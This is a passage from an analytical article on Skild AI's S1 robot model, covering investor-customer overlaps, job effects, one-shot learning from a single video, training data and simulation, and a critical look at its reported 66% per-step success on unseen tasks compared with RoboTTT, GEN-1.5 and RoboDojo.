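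These overlaps raise a concern about circular revenue. An investor can fund a start-up and then buy its product, so that some of the investor's money is recorded as sales. Higher sales help justify a higher valuation, which raises the value of the investor's shares. Suppose an investor spends $5 million a year on software it does not much need, and the market values the company at 50 times revenue. Those purchases would add $250 million to the valuation, and an investor with a 5% stake would gain $12.5 million on paper. Even if nobody intends this, a shareholder's order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated customer.

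The usual reply is that a company that wants a technology for its own factories has good reason both to buy it and to invest in its developer. NVIDIA is a reasonable example. Its vice-president of robotics, Deepu Talla, told Reuters that it was building $500 billion of infrastructure in the United States over three to four years, and that the factories would need to be more autonomous. With plans on that scale, NVIDIA needs factory robots whether or not it owns shares in Skild.

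LG CNS has also acted more like a buyer comparing suppliers than a captive customer. In June 2026 it signed a long-term partnership with Genesis AI, a competitor of Skild, to test general-purpose robots in manufacturing and logistics (Shin, 2026). Even if LG CNS had spent its entire 2025 investment on Skild's software within one year, that would have made up about 7% of the current run rate.

Skild did not name Foxconn, Sumitomo, Mitsui or ABM among its investors in January, which is some evidence that demand extends beyond its shareholders. But three of the four were at the pilot or planning stage in September, and the fourth is building servers for NVIDIA. Skild could largely settle the matter by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from its investors and the companies they control. A 10% share would be little cause for concern, but a 60% share would make the $100 million much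 weaker evidence of wider demand.

### Effects on workers

Gupta told the September conference that Skild is building technology to augment human work, not replace it, Crow reported. The founders made a similar case in January, predicting that robots would fill more than a million dangerous or undesirable jobs in the United States. That argument is strongest where employers can't find enough people, and it is weaker for some of the projects Skild describes, where people already do the work.

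In March, Skild described the assembly job at Foxconn's Houston factory as "a real task, currently done by humans". If robots take it over, Foxconn will need fewer people for that step, although it could move them to other work or hire more as it expands the factory. Wire harness production employs many people around the world because it is difficult to automate, so success at Sumitomo could affect far more jobs. In its post on the Fetch purchase, Skild described warehouse work such as moving objects between containers as "human-bottlenecked" and proposed to automate the whole process. That would probably reduce the number of warehouse jobs unless the warehouses also handled many more goods.

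LaGuardia fits Gupta's description better. The Skild robot takes air readings close to passengers, which the terminal's overhead sensors can't do, so it adds a service more than it takes over someone's job. The other supplier's cleaning robots overlap more with existing work. ABM says robots are "not about replacing people" and that it will move staff to jobs with more passenger contact. The terminal's operator hopes to use robots to clean some surfaces twice as often, which could add cleaning without reducing the number of cleaners.

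Neither Foxconn nor ABM has published staffing figures from before and after the robots arrived. Any effect on employment would still be small, because each site has so few machines. Pathak seems to expect a larger effect eventually. "This isn't happening overnight," he said in January, adding that there was time to prepare and that the long-term impact "can be a good thing".

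## How can a robot learn a task from one video?

S1 is meant to make post-training unnecessary. A person does the task once on camera, and the model works from the recording, using the same weights as for every other task.

### An example in the prompt

The idea of learning a task from an example comes from language models. In 2019, a company that wanted a model to sort customer complaints would collect thousands of labelled complaints and train the model further on them. Google's BERT worked this way, and Skild AI argues that robotics is still at that stage. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often learn a task from examples in its prompt instead.

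Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, an August 2026 post by one of Skild's competitors, illustrates this with a prompt containing two questions about books. The first, who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, comes with its answer, William Shakespeare. The second, who wrote *War and Peace*, has a blank for the answer, and the model fills in Leo Tolstoy. The information about Tolstoy was already in the model's weights from training. The Shakespeare example only shows what kind of answer to give, in this case a full name and nothing else.

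A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so adding an example to the prompt can change the output without changing the weights. Because the weights stay the same, the model keeps nothing afterwards and needs the example again the next time. More examples usually help. Generalist puts GPT-3's average accuracy across a wide set of language tasks at roughly 45% with one example and up to about 65% with around a hundred.

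S1 takes a video as its example and outputs movement, but much of the ability has to be in its weights beforehand. The video can show a robot that it should pour water into a pot, but it can't teach the robot from scratch to hold a watering can steady.

### Eleven minutes from recording to robot

Skild published a timeline of one such test. At 8:54 one evening, soil, a pot, a watering can and a plant arrived at its office. Staff spent the next 22 minutes moving furniture and setting up the scene. They started recording at 9:16, and by 9:22 they had one first-person video of someone potting the plant. The robot began the task at 9:27.

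Skild counts 11 minutes from demonstration to autonomous work. Including the set-up, it took 33 minutes. *Skild AI launches S1*, a blog post by the consultancy DataNorth, attributes most of the 11 minutes to setting up the scene, but Skild's timeline puts that work before the recording. Skild doesn't explain the five minutes between the end of the recording and the robot's first movement. Presumably someone had to load the video and put the plant and soil back where they started. The timeline stops when the robot begins, so it doesn't show how long the robot took or whether that attempt succeeded.

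Even 33 minutes is very short for robot training. Skild estimates that one video replaces several hundred recorded examples, and NVIDIA estimates that a person would need 50 to 100 hours to record that many.

When the robot starts, the video is already in the model's context, which is all the input it can consider at once. The robot's cameras add a view of the table in front of it. The model uses the video and the latest camera images to choose each movement until the plant is in the pot. Some of Skild's tasks take ten minutes and include dozens of steps, so the model also has to keep track of its progress. The latest images may not show this, because a pot of soil looks much the same before someone digs the planting hole and after they fill it in again.

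The model has to match the pot in the video to the pot on the table, then find movements for the robot that have the same effect as the person's. If the robot copied the path of the person's hands and the pot stood 20 centimetres further left than in the video, it would tip soil onto the table. The robot also has grippers instead of hands, and its cameras see the scene from another angle.

Skild gives a few examples of S1 doing this. In one, the person in the video waters a plant with a watering can, but the robot has only a cup of water, so it uses that. In another, the person drops an egg too early and makes a mess, while the robot does the same step with a controlled motion. These examples suggest that S1 responds to the purpose of a demonstration as well as to the movements in it. But Skild chose the clips, and it hasn't published how often S1 handles such substitutions correctly.

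### Training a model to use demonstrations

Skild pre-trained S1 on episodes in which only a video demonstration specified the task, without written instructions, so the model had to learn to use the video. The demonstration could come from a different room, camera angle or body, so copying positions from the video wouldn't work well. The model had to infer the demonstrator's goal and the role of each object in the new scene.

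The variety of training tasks matters as much as the format. Suppose that in every training episode that began with a mug on a table, someone put the mug on a shelf. A model could learn to put mugs on shelves and ignore the video. If other episodes began with the same scene but ended with someone washing the mug, filling it or hanging it on a hook, the model would need the video to identify the task. Skild argues that S1 learned to follow demonstrations because its training included this ambiguity across a very large and varied set of tasks. Skild's own results are consistent with this explanation. A model prompted by video did worse than one prompted by language when both had only 1,000 hours of training data, but overtook it with more data.

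Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn, and describe it as two loops. At each moment *t*, the model computes an action from the demonstration and from what the robot senses:

aₜ = f(D, oₜ; θ)

Here D is the demonstration, oₜ is the robot's camera images and other sensor readings, and θ stands for the model's weights. Pre-training is the outer loop. It searches for the weights that make the model's actions as close as possible to the correct ones, âₜ, averaged over many tasks:

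choose θ to minimise the average of error(f(D, oₜ; θ), âₜ)

The inner loop runs when someone uses the robot. D is now a new video, such as the one from 9:22, and θ stays fixed. In some older forms of meta-learning, the inner loop was a short round of extra training, but in S1 the model only processes the prompt.

This is the general form of the method, and Skild has not published its own version. It introduced S1 in a blog post and left the training details to later posts. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), published four weeks later and mainly about robot soccer, lists the kinds of data used to pre-train S1 but adds nothing about the model's design. Skild has not disclosed what type of network S1 is, how large it is, how it measures error or how much of its data came from each source.

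Skild has not explained how S1 handles long videos. At 30 frames a second, a ten-minute demonstration contains 18,000 images, and comparing each new camera image with all of them could easily make the network too slow to control a robot. Skild may shorten the video, compress it or keep only selected frames. Each method would lose different information, so knowing which one Skild uses would help predict where S1 fails.

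The amount of data is also uncertain. Pathak told Wessling that Skild had "millions of hours". The largest training run in Skild's published comparison used 100,000 hours, which the company describes as part of a filtered subset of its data. Skild hasn't said whether those millions of hours include time in simulation, which costs much less.

### Where the training data comes from

Skild draws on four kinds of data and rates each on three qualities. A high scalability rating means that collecting more data costs little.

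| Source | Closeness to the robot | Diversity | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held capture devices | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person human video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Teleoperation data is the closest match to what S1 has to produce, but according to Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026), most of it comes from laboratories or other places where robots already work, so it leaves out most of the variety of ordinary homes and workplaces. It is also hard to collect enough of it. In 2025 Skild AI estimated that even if everyone on Earth collected data, it would take years to reach 100 trillion recordings, or about 12,500 for each of the world's eight billion people. Skild chose that target itself, but even a far smaller one would be out of reach for a company with a few hundred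 operators.

Capture devices let people record demonstrations without a robot while keeping some of the precision of using one. A person might carry a gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached, or wear gloves that record the movement of each finger. Skild rates the hand-held devices in its table, and Pathak discussed gloves with Wessling.

First-person video needs only a camera on someone's head or chest, so people can record it in thousands of kitchens and workshops. But it doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed, and a human hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

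Simulation provides exact measurements of every joint and force, but a simulated surface never behaves quite like a real one. Simulation's diversity is listed as low in Skild's table, but Wessling reports that Pathak described it as very diverse. The two descriptions may refer to different kinds of diversity. A computer can endlessly vary the weight, friction and lighting of one scene, but someone has to design the scene and the task first.

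Skild argues for combining all four kinds of data because each makes up for what another lacks. It hasn't described how it uses each kind, but potting plants can serve as an illustration. First-person videos might show many people digging a hole before putting the plant in, with different pots and tools. Glove and teleoperation data could connect the digging to the movements of a gripper, and simulation could add practice at recovering when an object slips.

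Skild's training data mixture has changed as the company has moved away from post-training. In 2025 it saved targeted real-world data for post-training, according to its press release on Business Wire, but by September 2026 it listed gloves and teleoperation under pre-training. That makes sense for a model like S1, which has to learn how human video relates to a robot's hardware during pre-training if there is no later stage to teach it.

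The quality of data matters as well as the quantity, and Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection. It checks that the movements in its recordings are precise, that the task makes sense as a whole and that the labels are accurate.

Pathak says that most competitors concentrate on one source of training data, which Skild's post calls short-sighted. The evidence for that criticism is less clear. Generalist pre-trained GEN-1.5, its own one-shot model, without simulation data, and Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a predecessor pre-trained without robot data. Skild could test its view by removing one source at a time and measuring how much worse S1 performs, but it has not published such a test.

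### The role of simulation

Skild does much of its simulated training with NVIDIA's software. Isaac Sim provides the virtual rooms, objects and robots. Isaac Lab runs reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries many actions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Newton, a physics engine, calculates what happens when a gripper touches something, including the forces and pressures.

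According to an NVIDIA profile written before S1, Skild used these tools to simulate thousands of robots at once, with different bodies and in different surroundings, and gathered what NVIDIA calls a millennium of experience within days. The simulated robots could fail as often as necessary without breaking anything. NVIDIA considers this essential because a robot has far more ways to fail than to succeed, and nobody could record every kind of failure with real machines.

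Another set of tools, Cosmos, works on images and video. It can change the lighting or appearance of a recording in response to a text prompt, so one recording of a kitchen becomes several that look different. It also turns videos into structured descriptions and helps Skild label and filter them.

Contact remains difficult to simulate. NVIDIA and Skild are developing software to calculate how robots touch, grip and move solid objects, and they plan to add it to Newton. Several of S1's best-known demonstrations involve soil, pancake batter or ground coffee, which don't behave like solid objects. Simulation probably contributed less to those tasks than to assembly work, though NVIDIA doesn't say how much it contributed to each task.

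### Earlier research and LocoFormer

Generalist traces teaching robots by example to a 1954 patent for Unimate, the first industrial robot. An operator could teach it by guiding its arm, and it then repeated the recorded positions, much as a robot programmed by pendant does today. MIT's Copy Demo of 1970 came closer to what S1 does. A robot looked at a structure of toy blocks and built a copy from its own blocks, so it had to reproduce a result instead of a movement.

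Later researchers trained neural networks to imitate a new task after one demonstration. According to Generalist, these systems worked only on a limited set of variations, or with particular objects, types of task or sensors. For example, a system trained to copy arrangements of blocks could copy a new arrangement but would not have been able to open a jar.

Skild's own work began with walking. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) presents a single policy that controls legged and wheeled robots without being given any description of their bodies. The policy's context consists of the robot's recent movements and the sensor readings that followed. If the policy commands a knee to bend and the knee doesn't move, that failure enters the context, and the policy can take it into account in its next command.

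To train the policy, the researchers generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. They varied the order of the joints, the weight of the body and its distribution, among other things. A policy that memorised how to control one body would have failed on most of the others, so reinforcement learning favoured policies that first identified what kind of body they were controlling.

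Most walking policies use only a few hundred milliseconds of history, which is too little to identify an unfamiliar body. LocoFormer processes its history in segments and keeps the previous segment's results in memory. Each layer of the network can use information from one segment further back than the layer below. With six layers and segments of 128 time steps, the oldest information can be 896 steps old, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

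The robot also keeps its memory after a fall. During training, a simulated robot could make several attempts and was scored on all of them together. An early fall could therefore improve the total score if it provided information that helped later. The approach resembles a 2016 method called RL², which Liu and colleagues cite as an earlier example of training a policy across several attempts so that it learns from its mistakes.

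LocoFormer was tested in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in its training data. Each robot's score was the distance it covered towards a randomly chosen goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 1,000 environments.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Policy given a description of the body but only a short memory | 0.78 |
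| Policy with an older type of memory network | 0.37 |
| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 |

The most informative comparison is with the policy that scored 0.78, which did worse than LocoFormer even though it was given the robot's dimensions and LocoFormer had to infer them. Practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

The researchers also put LocoFormer on real robots and then damaged or altered them. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. A robot began stepping when they locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place at first, then walked on what remained by swinging its thighs widely. The main text gives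 the time for this last adaptation as seven to eight seconds, but a caption gives tens of seconds.

These real-world cases are less reliable evidence than the simulations because Liu and colleagues don't report how many times they tried each one. They also acknowledge two drawbacks. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, although that is very little per robot when spread over 100,000 robots. Someone also had to design the rules for generating the robots by hand, and they expect that to be hard for other kinds of problems.

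That second limitation helps explain why Skild needed a different approach for S1. Nobody has a program that can generate every household and factory task the way one can generate legs of every length. Skild instead used recordings of people and robots, and the context changed from the robot's own experience to someone else's demonstration. The company says it saw first signs of success on short manipulation tasks about six months before S1's release.

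### One-shot learning at NVIDIA and Generalist

In the summer of 2026, two other groups published systems that learn from one example. The two systems work differently, and both groups disclose more about their methods than Skild does.

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, started with GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, where most of them work. Like most robot models, it used only the current camera images. They wanted it to use several minutes of history without slowing down, so they added small networks whose weights change while the robot is working. The model's other weights stay fixed. At each time step, a small network updates its "fast" weights W by the rule

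Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L

The error L measures how badly the small network matches one summary of the current input to another. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. η sets the size of the step. After thousands of steps, the fast weights hold a compressed record of what has happened. The record stays the same size, so the thousandth movement takes no longer to compute than the first. The longest version covers about 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes.

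This blurs the definition of in-context learning, since some weights do change. The user doesn't notice a difference, because nobody has to collect a dataset or start a training run. But Skild says S1 doesn't need even these weight updates.

Jiang and colleagues tested one-shot learning on an electronic toy kit whose parts can form 80 different circuits. They trained the robot on 20 of them and, for each, also filmed a person assembling the circuit by hand 5 to 20 times. They then joined a human video to a robot recording of the same circuit and computed the training error only on the robot's part, so the human video served only as context. Their method is a published example of the kind of training that Skild describes in general terms, although S1's version may differ.

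In the test, a person built a circuit that was not among the 20, someone reset the table, and the robot tried to build the same circuit. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so the robot could tell which circuit to build only from the video. It succeeded in six of ten attempts. A version with simpler memory failed all ten, often because it picked up the wrong parts or used them in the wrong order.

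Ten attempts is a small sample, but the comparison is convincing because both versions saw the same videos. The result is also narrow, because the robot had already trained on six hours of circuit assembly and needed the video only to learn which circuit to build. The same system completed a five-minute, ten-stage assembly in two of ten attempts, but it learned that task through five hours of training, not from a video.

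Generalist AI, by contrast, never trained its GEN-1.5 model to learn from demonstrations, but found that it could. The company puts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, usually recorded with a pair of hand-held grippers, into the model's 30-second context, and the robot then attempts the task. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money from a wallet.

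Generalist can't fully explain this, but it suggests that one possible reason is the repetition in physical work. Someone who folds 20 shirts in a row makes nearly the same movements each time, so a model trained to predict the next movement does better if it uses the movements from the previous shirt. The model would then use a demonstration in the prompt in the same way. If that is right, a model might acquire some in-context learning from ordinary recordings, without the special episodes that Skild designed. Skild's method could still produce more of it, but no published experiment has compared the two approaches on the same data.

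The prompts also differ, since GEN-1.5's usually include the grippers' movements along with the video, while S1 gets only a video. Generalist reports that its robot can sometimes copy a person who uses bare hands in front of its cameras, but gives no success rate. Generalist also put two separate demonstrations in one prompt, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did one and then the other, adding the movements needed in between.

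| System | Prompt | Length of task learned from one example | Relation to training data | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | Sensor readings and movements | Seconds | Tasks not deliberately included | 59% of attempts |
| RoboTTT | Video of a person, seen by the robot's cameras | About one minute | Familiar task, new arrangement | 6 of 10 attempts |
| S1 | Video of a person | Up to ten minutes | Tasks absent, according to Skild | 66% of individual steps |

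The systems can't be ranked by the last column, because finishing a step is easier than finishing a task. The table does support Skild's claim that earlier systems covered tasks that were short or already familiar. If Skild is right about its training data, S1 is the only one of the three that attempted long tasks that were new to it.

For short tasks, however, a single prompt may not be the best option. Generalist raised GEN-1.5's average success rate from 59% to 83% by giving it five minutes of recordings per task (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small training updates. A factory that could spare five minutes would have little reason to settle for 59%. Skild's comparison of one video with days of data collection is therefore more persuasive for a ten-minute task, where even 50 demonstrations would take more than eight hours.

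### What is pre-training for?

Skild argues that the main and perhaps only purpose of pre-training is to enable in-context learning. The argument depends on its claim that, with enough task data, a policy trained from scratch can match a post-trained foundation model.

As evidence, Skild cites *FACTR 2* (2026), by Steven Oh, Jason Jingzhou Liu and colleagues, with Pathak as the last author. The paper is about giving cheap robot arms a sense of touch, and it does not contain that comparison. The researchers trained a small network to predict how much torque an arm's motors need to move through empty air. They subtracted this from the motors' actual torque to estimate how hard the arm was pressing against something. They then trained policies that used this signal, with more training on the moments around contact, when robots most often fail.

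They tested these policies on five tasks, including assembling toy bricks and screwing on a cap, with 250 demonstrations of each. The part of each policy that chooses movements started from scratch, but the policies appear to have relied on some pre-training, because they processed camera images with DINOv3, a vision network that Meta had trained on a huge collection of images. The best general setting completed about 82% of the stages in the tasks on average, which shows that a policy can do fairly well without robot pre-training. But the experiment compared it only with policies that had the same basic design and also started from scratch. It didn't include a post-trained foundation model, so it can't show that the two approaches perform equally well at their best.

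Skild's claim could still be true, since pre-training plausibly matters less as task data accumulates. But other results suggest that pre-training has uses besides in-context learning. Generalist reports that in some tests GEN-1 matched its predecessor with a tenth of the task data. That would save a lot of money for a company that has to pay people to record demonstrations, even if peak performance stayed the same.

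RoboTTT provides more direct evidence that pre-training affects performance after post-training. Jiang and colleagues pre-trained several versions of their model with different amounts of history, then post-trained all of them on the same tasks. Average task completion was 43.9% for the version pre-trained with about half a minute of history and 71.5% for the version with more than four minutes. But the robots had only five to eight hours of data for each task, whereas Skild's argument concerns tens to hundreds of hours. Testing that argument would require giving that much data to two policies of the same design, only one of them pre-trained, and checking whether the pre-trained one still performs better.

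## How well did the model do on tasks it had never seen?

In Skild's own tests on tasks that were not in the training data, a model prompted by video got 66% of the steps right, while a matching model prompted by written instructions got 9%. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. But people stepped in after failures, and Skild has not published how often a robot finished a whole task without help.

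### Video prompts and written instructions

Skild AI trained pairs of models on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data. In each pair, one model took a video of the task as its prompt and the other took a written instruction, as a VLA does. The two had the same training data, computing power and architecture, except for the component that converts the prompt into numbers, so any difference between their scores should come from the type of prompt. That would not be true of a comparison between S1 and another company's model.

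Skild tested the models on two private sets of tasks, one drawn from the training data and one absent from it. Each task took four to eight minutes, according to *Skild AI S1* (Kira, 2026), a post on the software company eesel's blog.

| Tasks | Training data | Video prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Seen | 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| Unseen | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

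The text of Skild's post leaves out the middle row. The two scores in that row come from Kira and from *硅谷今日最热具身模型！不用后训练，看一遍就学会* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), and the two sources agree.

Written instructions worked better than videos on familiar tasks when data was scarce. According to Skild, a sentence contains little information, so a model can learn fairly quickly which task it refers to. A video contains far more, and a model with few examples may respond to details that don't matter, such as the colour of the table. With more data, videos worked better, which Skild attributes to the ambiguity of language. "Put the cup on the shelf" allows either arm and any position on the shelf, while a video shows one way of doing it.

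Skild gives two reasons why video did so much better than written instructions on unseen tasks. First, a written instruction doesn't help much with a movement the model has never learned. A video shows how to tilt a spatula, which the words "flip the pancake" don't describe, and the model can relate the video to movements it has already learned. Second, a long task may combine familiar movements in an order that a video shows in full but no short sentence can specify.

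The second reason makes it important to know what instructions the other model received. Skild has not said whether it gave the model one sentence for the whole eight-minute task or a new sentence for every step. If the model was told only "make pour-over coffee", the 9% score partly reflects how little that sentence conveys. A list of thirty instructions might have raised the score, though it would probably not have helped as much with new movements.

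DataNorth points out that Skild published no trial counts or error bars. If Skild graded 100 steps for each model, the margin of error on a score of 66% would be about nine percentage points in either direction, and wider if failures tended to occur in the same runs. A gap of 57 points would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the gaps of seven and ten points on familiar tasks might be due to chance.

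It is also unclear how closely the 66% score reflects the performance of the S1 that customers are testing. NVIDIA attributes the score to S1, but Skild trained the models in this comparison on a filtered subset of its data. If the released model was trained on more data, it may do better.

### From single steps to finished tasks

The 66% is the robot's average success rate per step. A person helped the robot recover from failures so that Skild could grade every step. For example, if the robot knocked over the coffee funnel at step four, someone could stand the funnel back up so the robot could try step five. This is a sensible way to find out which steps a robot can do, because otherwise an early mistake would prevent a fair test of the later ones. But the 66% doesn't measure how often the robot finishes the whole job alone, which is what a customer wants to know.

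If each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the earlier steps, the robot finishes a task of *n* steps without a failure with probability

P(finished) = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 66% of the time would finish a ten-step task about 1.6% of the time. On average it would fail 3.4 of the ten steps, and a person might have to intervene each time.

| Success per step | Ten-step task finished | Twenty-step task finished |
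|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 89% | 31% | 10% |
| 96% | 66% | 44% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 99% |

Small differences in the success rate per step become large over a whole task. The video model led 96% to 89% on familiar tasks. At those rates per step, it would finish more than four times as many twenty-step tasks. To finish twenty steps 99% of the time, a robot could fail only about one step in 2,000. Twenty steps is on the low side, since Skild's longest demonstrations contain dozens.

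Retries could improve these figures a great deal. Skild AI reports that S1 often tries again after a failure, and that it did so while assembling a skateboard wheel, a task it had not trained on. If a robot succeeded at 66% of steps on the first attempt and could retry each failed step once with the same odds, it would finish a ten-step task 29% of the time. With up to two retries per step, that would rise to 67%. However, the 66% may already include some of this benefit, because Skild has not said whether a step that succeeds on the second attempt counts as a success. Some failures also can't be retried, such as dropping an egg on the floor.

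The formula treats all steps as equally hard, and they rarely are. Suppose five of the ten steps succeed 92% of the time and the other five succeed 40% of the time. The average is still 66%, but the robot finishes only 0.7% of its attempts because it has to get through every hard step. Differences between tasks raise the completion rate instead. If half of the tasks had a success rate of 92% per step and the other half had 40%, the robot would finish 43% of its attempts at the easier tasks and almost none at the harder ones, or about 22% overall.

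Steps can also depend on each other. A badly placed coffee filter may spoil every later step, while a robot that starts with all the objects in easy reach may do well throughout. If the score already counts retries, the true completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 66%. It would be 66% if the robot did 66% of its runs perfectly and failed at every step in the rest, and zero if every run contained a few failures.

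One published account implies a much better result. In *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, Mossalgue describes the score as an average of "cumulative success" across steps. A step would then count only if the robot had also done all the earlier steps correctly. To average 66% over ten steps, a robot would need to get about 92% of individual steps right, and it would complete all ten in about 45% of attempts.

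The 66% is more likely to be an ordinary per-step success rate than a cumulative one. Skild's written definition does not contain the word "cumulative", and NVIDIA describes the figure as the success rate "at each step". The human help also fits the per-step reading better, because a cumulative score counts every step after the first failure as a failure, so there would be no reason to put the scene right and continue. Skild could remove the doubt by publishing how many runs the robot finished unaided.

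### One video and 380 demonstrations

Skild AI also tested how much post-training the language-prompted model would need to match the model prompted with a single video. It post-trained the language-prompted model on the unseen tasks with between one and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations. The language-prompted model matched the video-prompted model's 66% after roughly 380 demonstrations and reached 86% with 2,000. Skild estimated the 380 figure from tests with fewer and more demonstrations.

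NVIDIA's estimate of 50 to 100 hours for those 380 demonstrations means 8 to 16 minutes each, which is plausible for tasks of four to eight minutes if someone has to reset the scene every time. At that pace, 2,000 demonstrations would take about 260 to 530 hours. That is a lot of work for one task, but under the simple formula above, raising the score from 66% to 86% would increase the share of ten-step tasks finished from 1.6% to 22%. A company that plans to run the same task for years might find the work worthwhile.

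The choice between one video and hundreds of demonstrations is also somewhat artificial, because Skild post-trained only the model that had started at 9% and reported no result for a video-prompted model with some post-training. Such a model would start much higher and might need far fewer demonstrations to reach 86%. Mossalgue suggests showing the robot the task once, seeing where it fails, and collecting data for those parts. Generalist's results on short tasks, where five minutes of recordings improved GEN-1.5 considerably, suggest this could work.

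Skild expects post-training's lead to shrink as it pre-trains on more data. That is plausible, since the video-prompted model improved with scale, but post-training also starts from a pre-trained model, so it may improve too.

### Moving and replacing the objects

A robot at work will seldom find every object exactly where it was during training or in the video. Skild AI measured the effect of such differences at five levels of change.

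| Level | Change to the scene |
|---|---|
| L1 | None |
| L2 | Every object moved 15 cm and turned 30° at random |
| L3 | Every object moved 30 cm and turned 45° at random |
| L4 | Different objects with the same uses, and height changes of about 15 cm |
| L5 | Objects placed so that the opposite arm has to do half the actions |

In the first test, Skild took one task that the models had learned under a narrow range of conditions and gradually moved the scene further from those conditions. The language-prompted model handled small shifts but performed much worse when new objects or positions required new movements. At L5, its success rate fell up to three times as much as the video-prompted model's.

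Skild's explanation is that a video can show the robot a plan suited to the new scene. For instance, if a box is now on the left, the person in the video can pick it up with the left hand. This is an advantage over a written instruction, but someone has to record a suitable video.

In the second test, Skild kept the training conditions fixed and changed the scene relative to the video. The model still did well when Skild moved objects or replaced them with others that had the same use. Its success rate fell sharply only at L5, where the video showed one arm doing work that the robot had to do with the other. Factory staff could therefore probably move a parts bin by 15 cm and keep using the same video, but they might need a new video if they moved the bin to the other side of the robot.

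These levels cover the position and type of object, but not clutter, lighting or background. Skild also changed the lighting, swapped objects and slid them away while S1 was working. Skild reports that S1 still finished the task, but doesn't say how many times it tried this.

Other robot policies have had serious trouble with such changes. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on a benchmark of simulated and real-robot tasks. One part varied the background, lighting and objects and added up to 25 irrelevant items to the table. The best policy overall scored 22 out of 100 for progress in the standard scenes but only 1.6 in the altered ones. The most robust of the leading policies fell from 21 to 7. Skild's results don't rule out a similar weakness in S1.

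### What counts as an unseen task

Skild calls a task unseen if it does not appear in the pre-training data. Its four examples are potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. Each combines movements that Skild says are new, such as digging a hole in soil, pressing a paper filter into a funnel or flipping a pancake, with familiar movements in a new order, such as picking up a cup.

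The best-known example of a new movement is flipping a pancake. Pathak told Wessling that after the robot did this, Skild was "so paranoid" that it searched all of its millions of hours of data for any kind of flip and found none. He said the ability emerged from the way the spatula moved in the video.

Watching even one million hours of recordings would take a person more than a century, so the search must have been largely automatic, but Skild hasn't described it. A search for labels such as "flip" or "turn over" would miss incompletely labeled recordings, such as a cooking video in which someone turns an omelette in passing. Even if a few such clips existed, the result would still be interesting, because a handful of examples among millions of hours would not normally teach a model a new movement.

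The model's training data probably included movements similar to parts of a pancake flip. To flip a pancake, a robot has to hold a tool, slide it under a flat object, lift it and turn its wrist. Recordings of people serving cake or scraping a pan would cover some of these steps. Whether the flip is a new skill or a new combination of old ones then depends on how finely one divides up a movement. Skild cites a related point by Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at NVIDIA, who wrote that the success of in-context learning depends partly on how much the test differs from the training data.

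Skild could also have tuned the model to a task without training on it. 量子位 dates the first pancake flip to May 2026, three months before the release, and Skild says it kept changing its data and training methods in between. If engineers chose between versions partly by how well each one made pancakes, the final model would be better at pancakes than at a task nobody at Skild had thought of. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping some test tasks hidden until the model is finished. Skild has not said whether it did this for its 66% result.

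The average also combines the two kinds of novelty. Suppose eight steps in ten use familiar movements and two use new ones. A model that succeeded at 80% of the familiar steps and 10% of the new ones would score 66% overall. That score would suggest it learns new tasks well, even though it rarely managed a new movement. The pancake video shows that S1 can perform at least one step with a new movement, but measuring how often it succeeds at such steps would require a separate score.

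Even new combinations of familiar skills are hard for robot models. *RoboDojo* includes eight simulated tasks that require skills from the training data in new contexts, with new written instructions. The best policy completed 1.7% of its attempts, while people controlling the same simulated robot completed about 80%. This makes Skild's 9% for written instructions easier to believe, although Skild counted steps and Chen and colleagues counted whole tasks.

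### Benchmarks that count finished tasks

*RoboDojo* reports both the share of tasks each policy finished and a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress, which lets readers see how much the two can differ.

| Test | Partial progress | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Skild's video-prompted model, unseen tasks | 66% of steps, with human help | Not published |
| Best policy, long tasks in simulation | 25.7 | 14.9% |
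| Best policy, real robots | 22.9 | 12.8% |
| Human operators, all simulated tasks | 80.4 | 76.0% |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others. In a *RoboDojo* simulation, nobody corrects the scene after a failure, so a robot that gets stuck early can lose credit for later steps too. S1 would probably get a lower partial score under those rules than under Skild's.

The real-robot test had 18 tasks on three models of two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each task. Three people scored every attempt without knowing which policy they were watching. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, finishing 12.8% of its attempts, while skilled human operators controlling the same robots finished all of theirs. Another policy, X-VLA, scored 37 out of 100 for standing up bottles with one of the robots but never completed the task in ten attempts. These policies had all trained on 100 demonstrations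 of each task, so none of the tasks were new to them.

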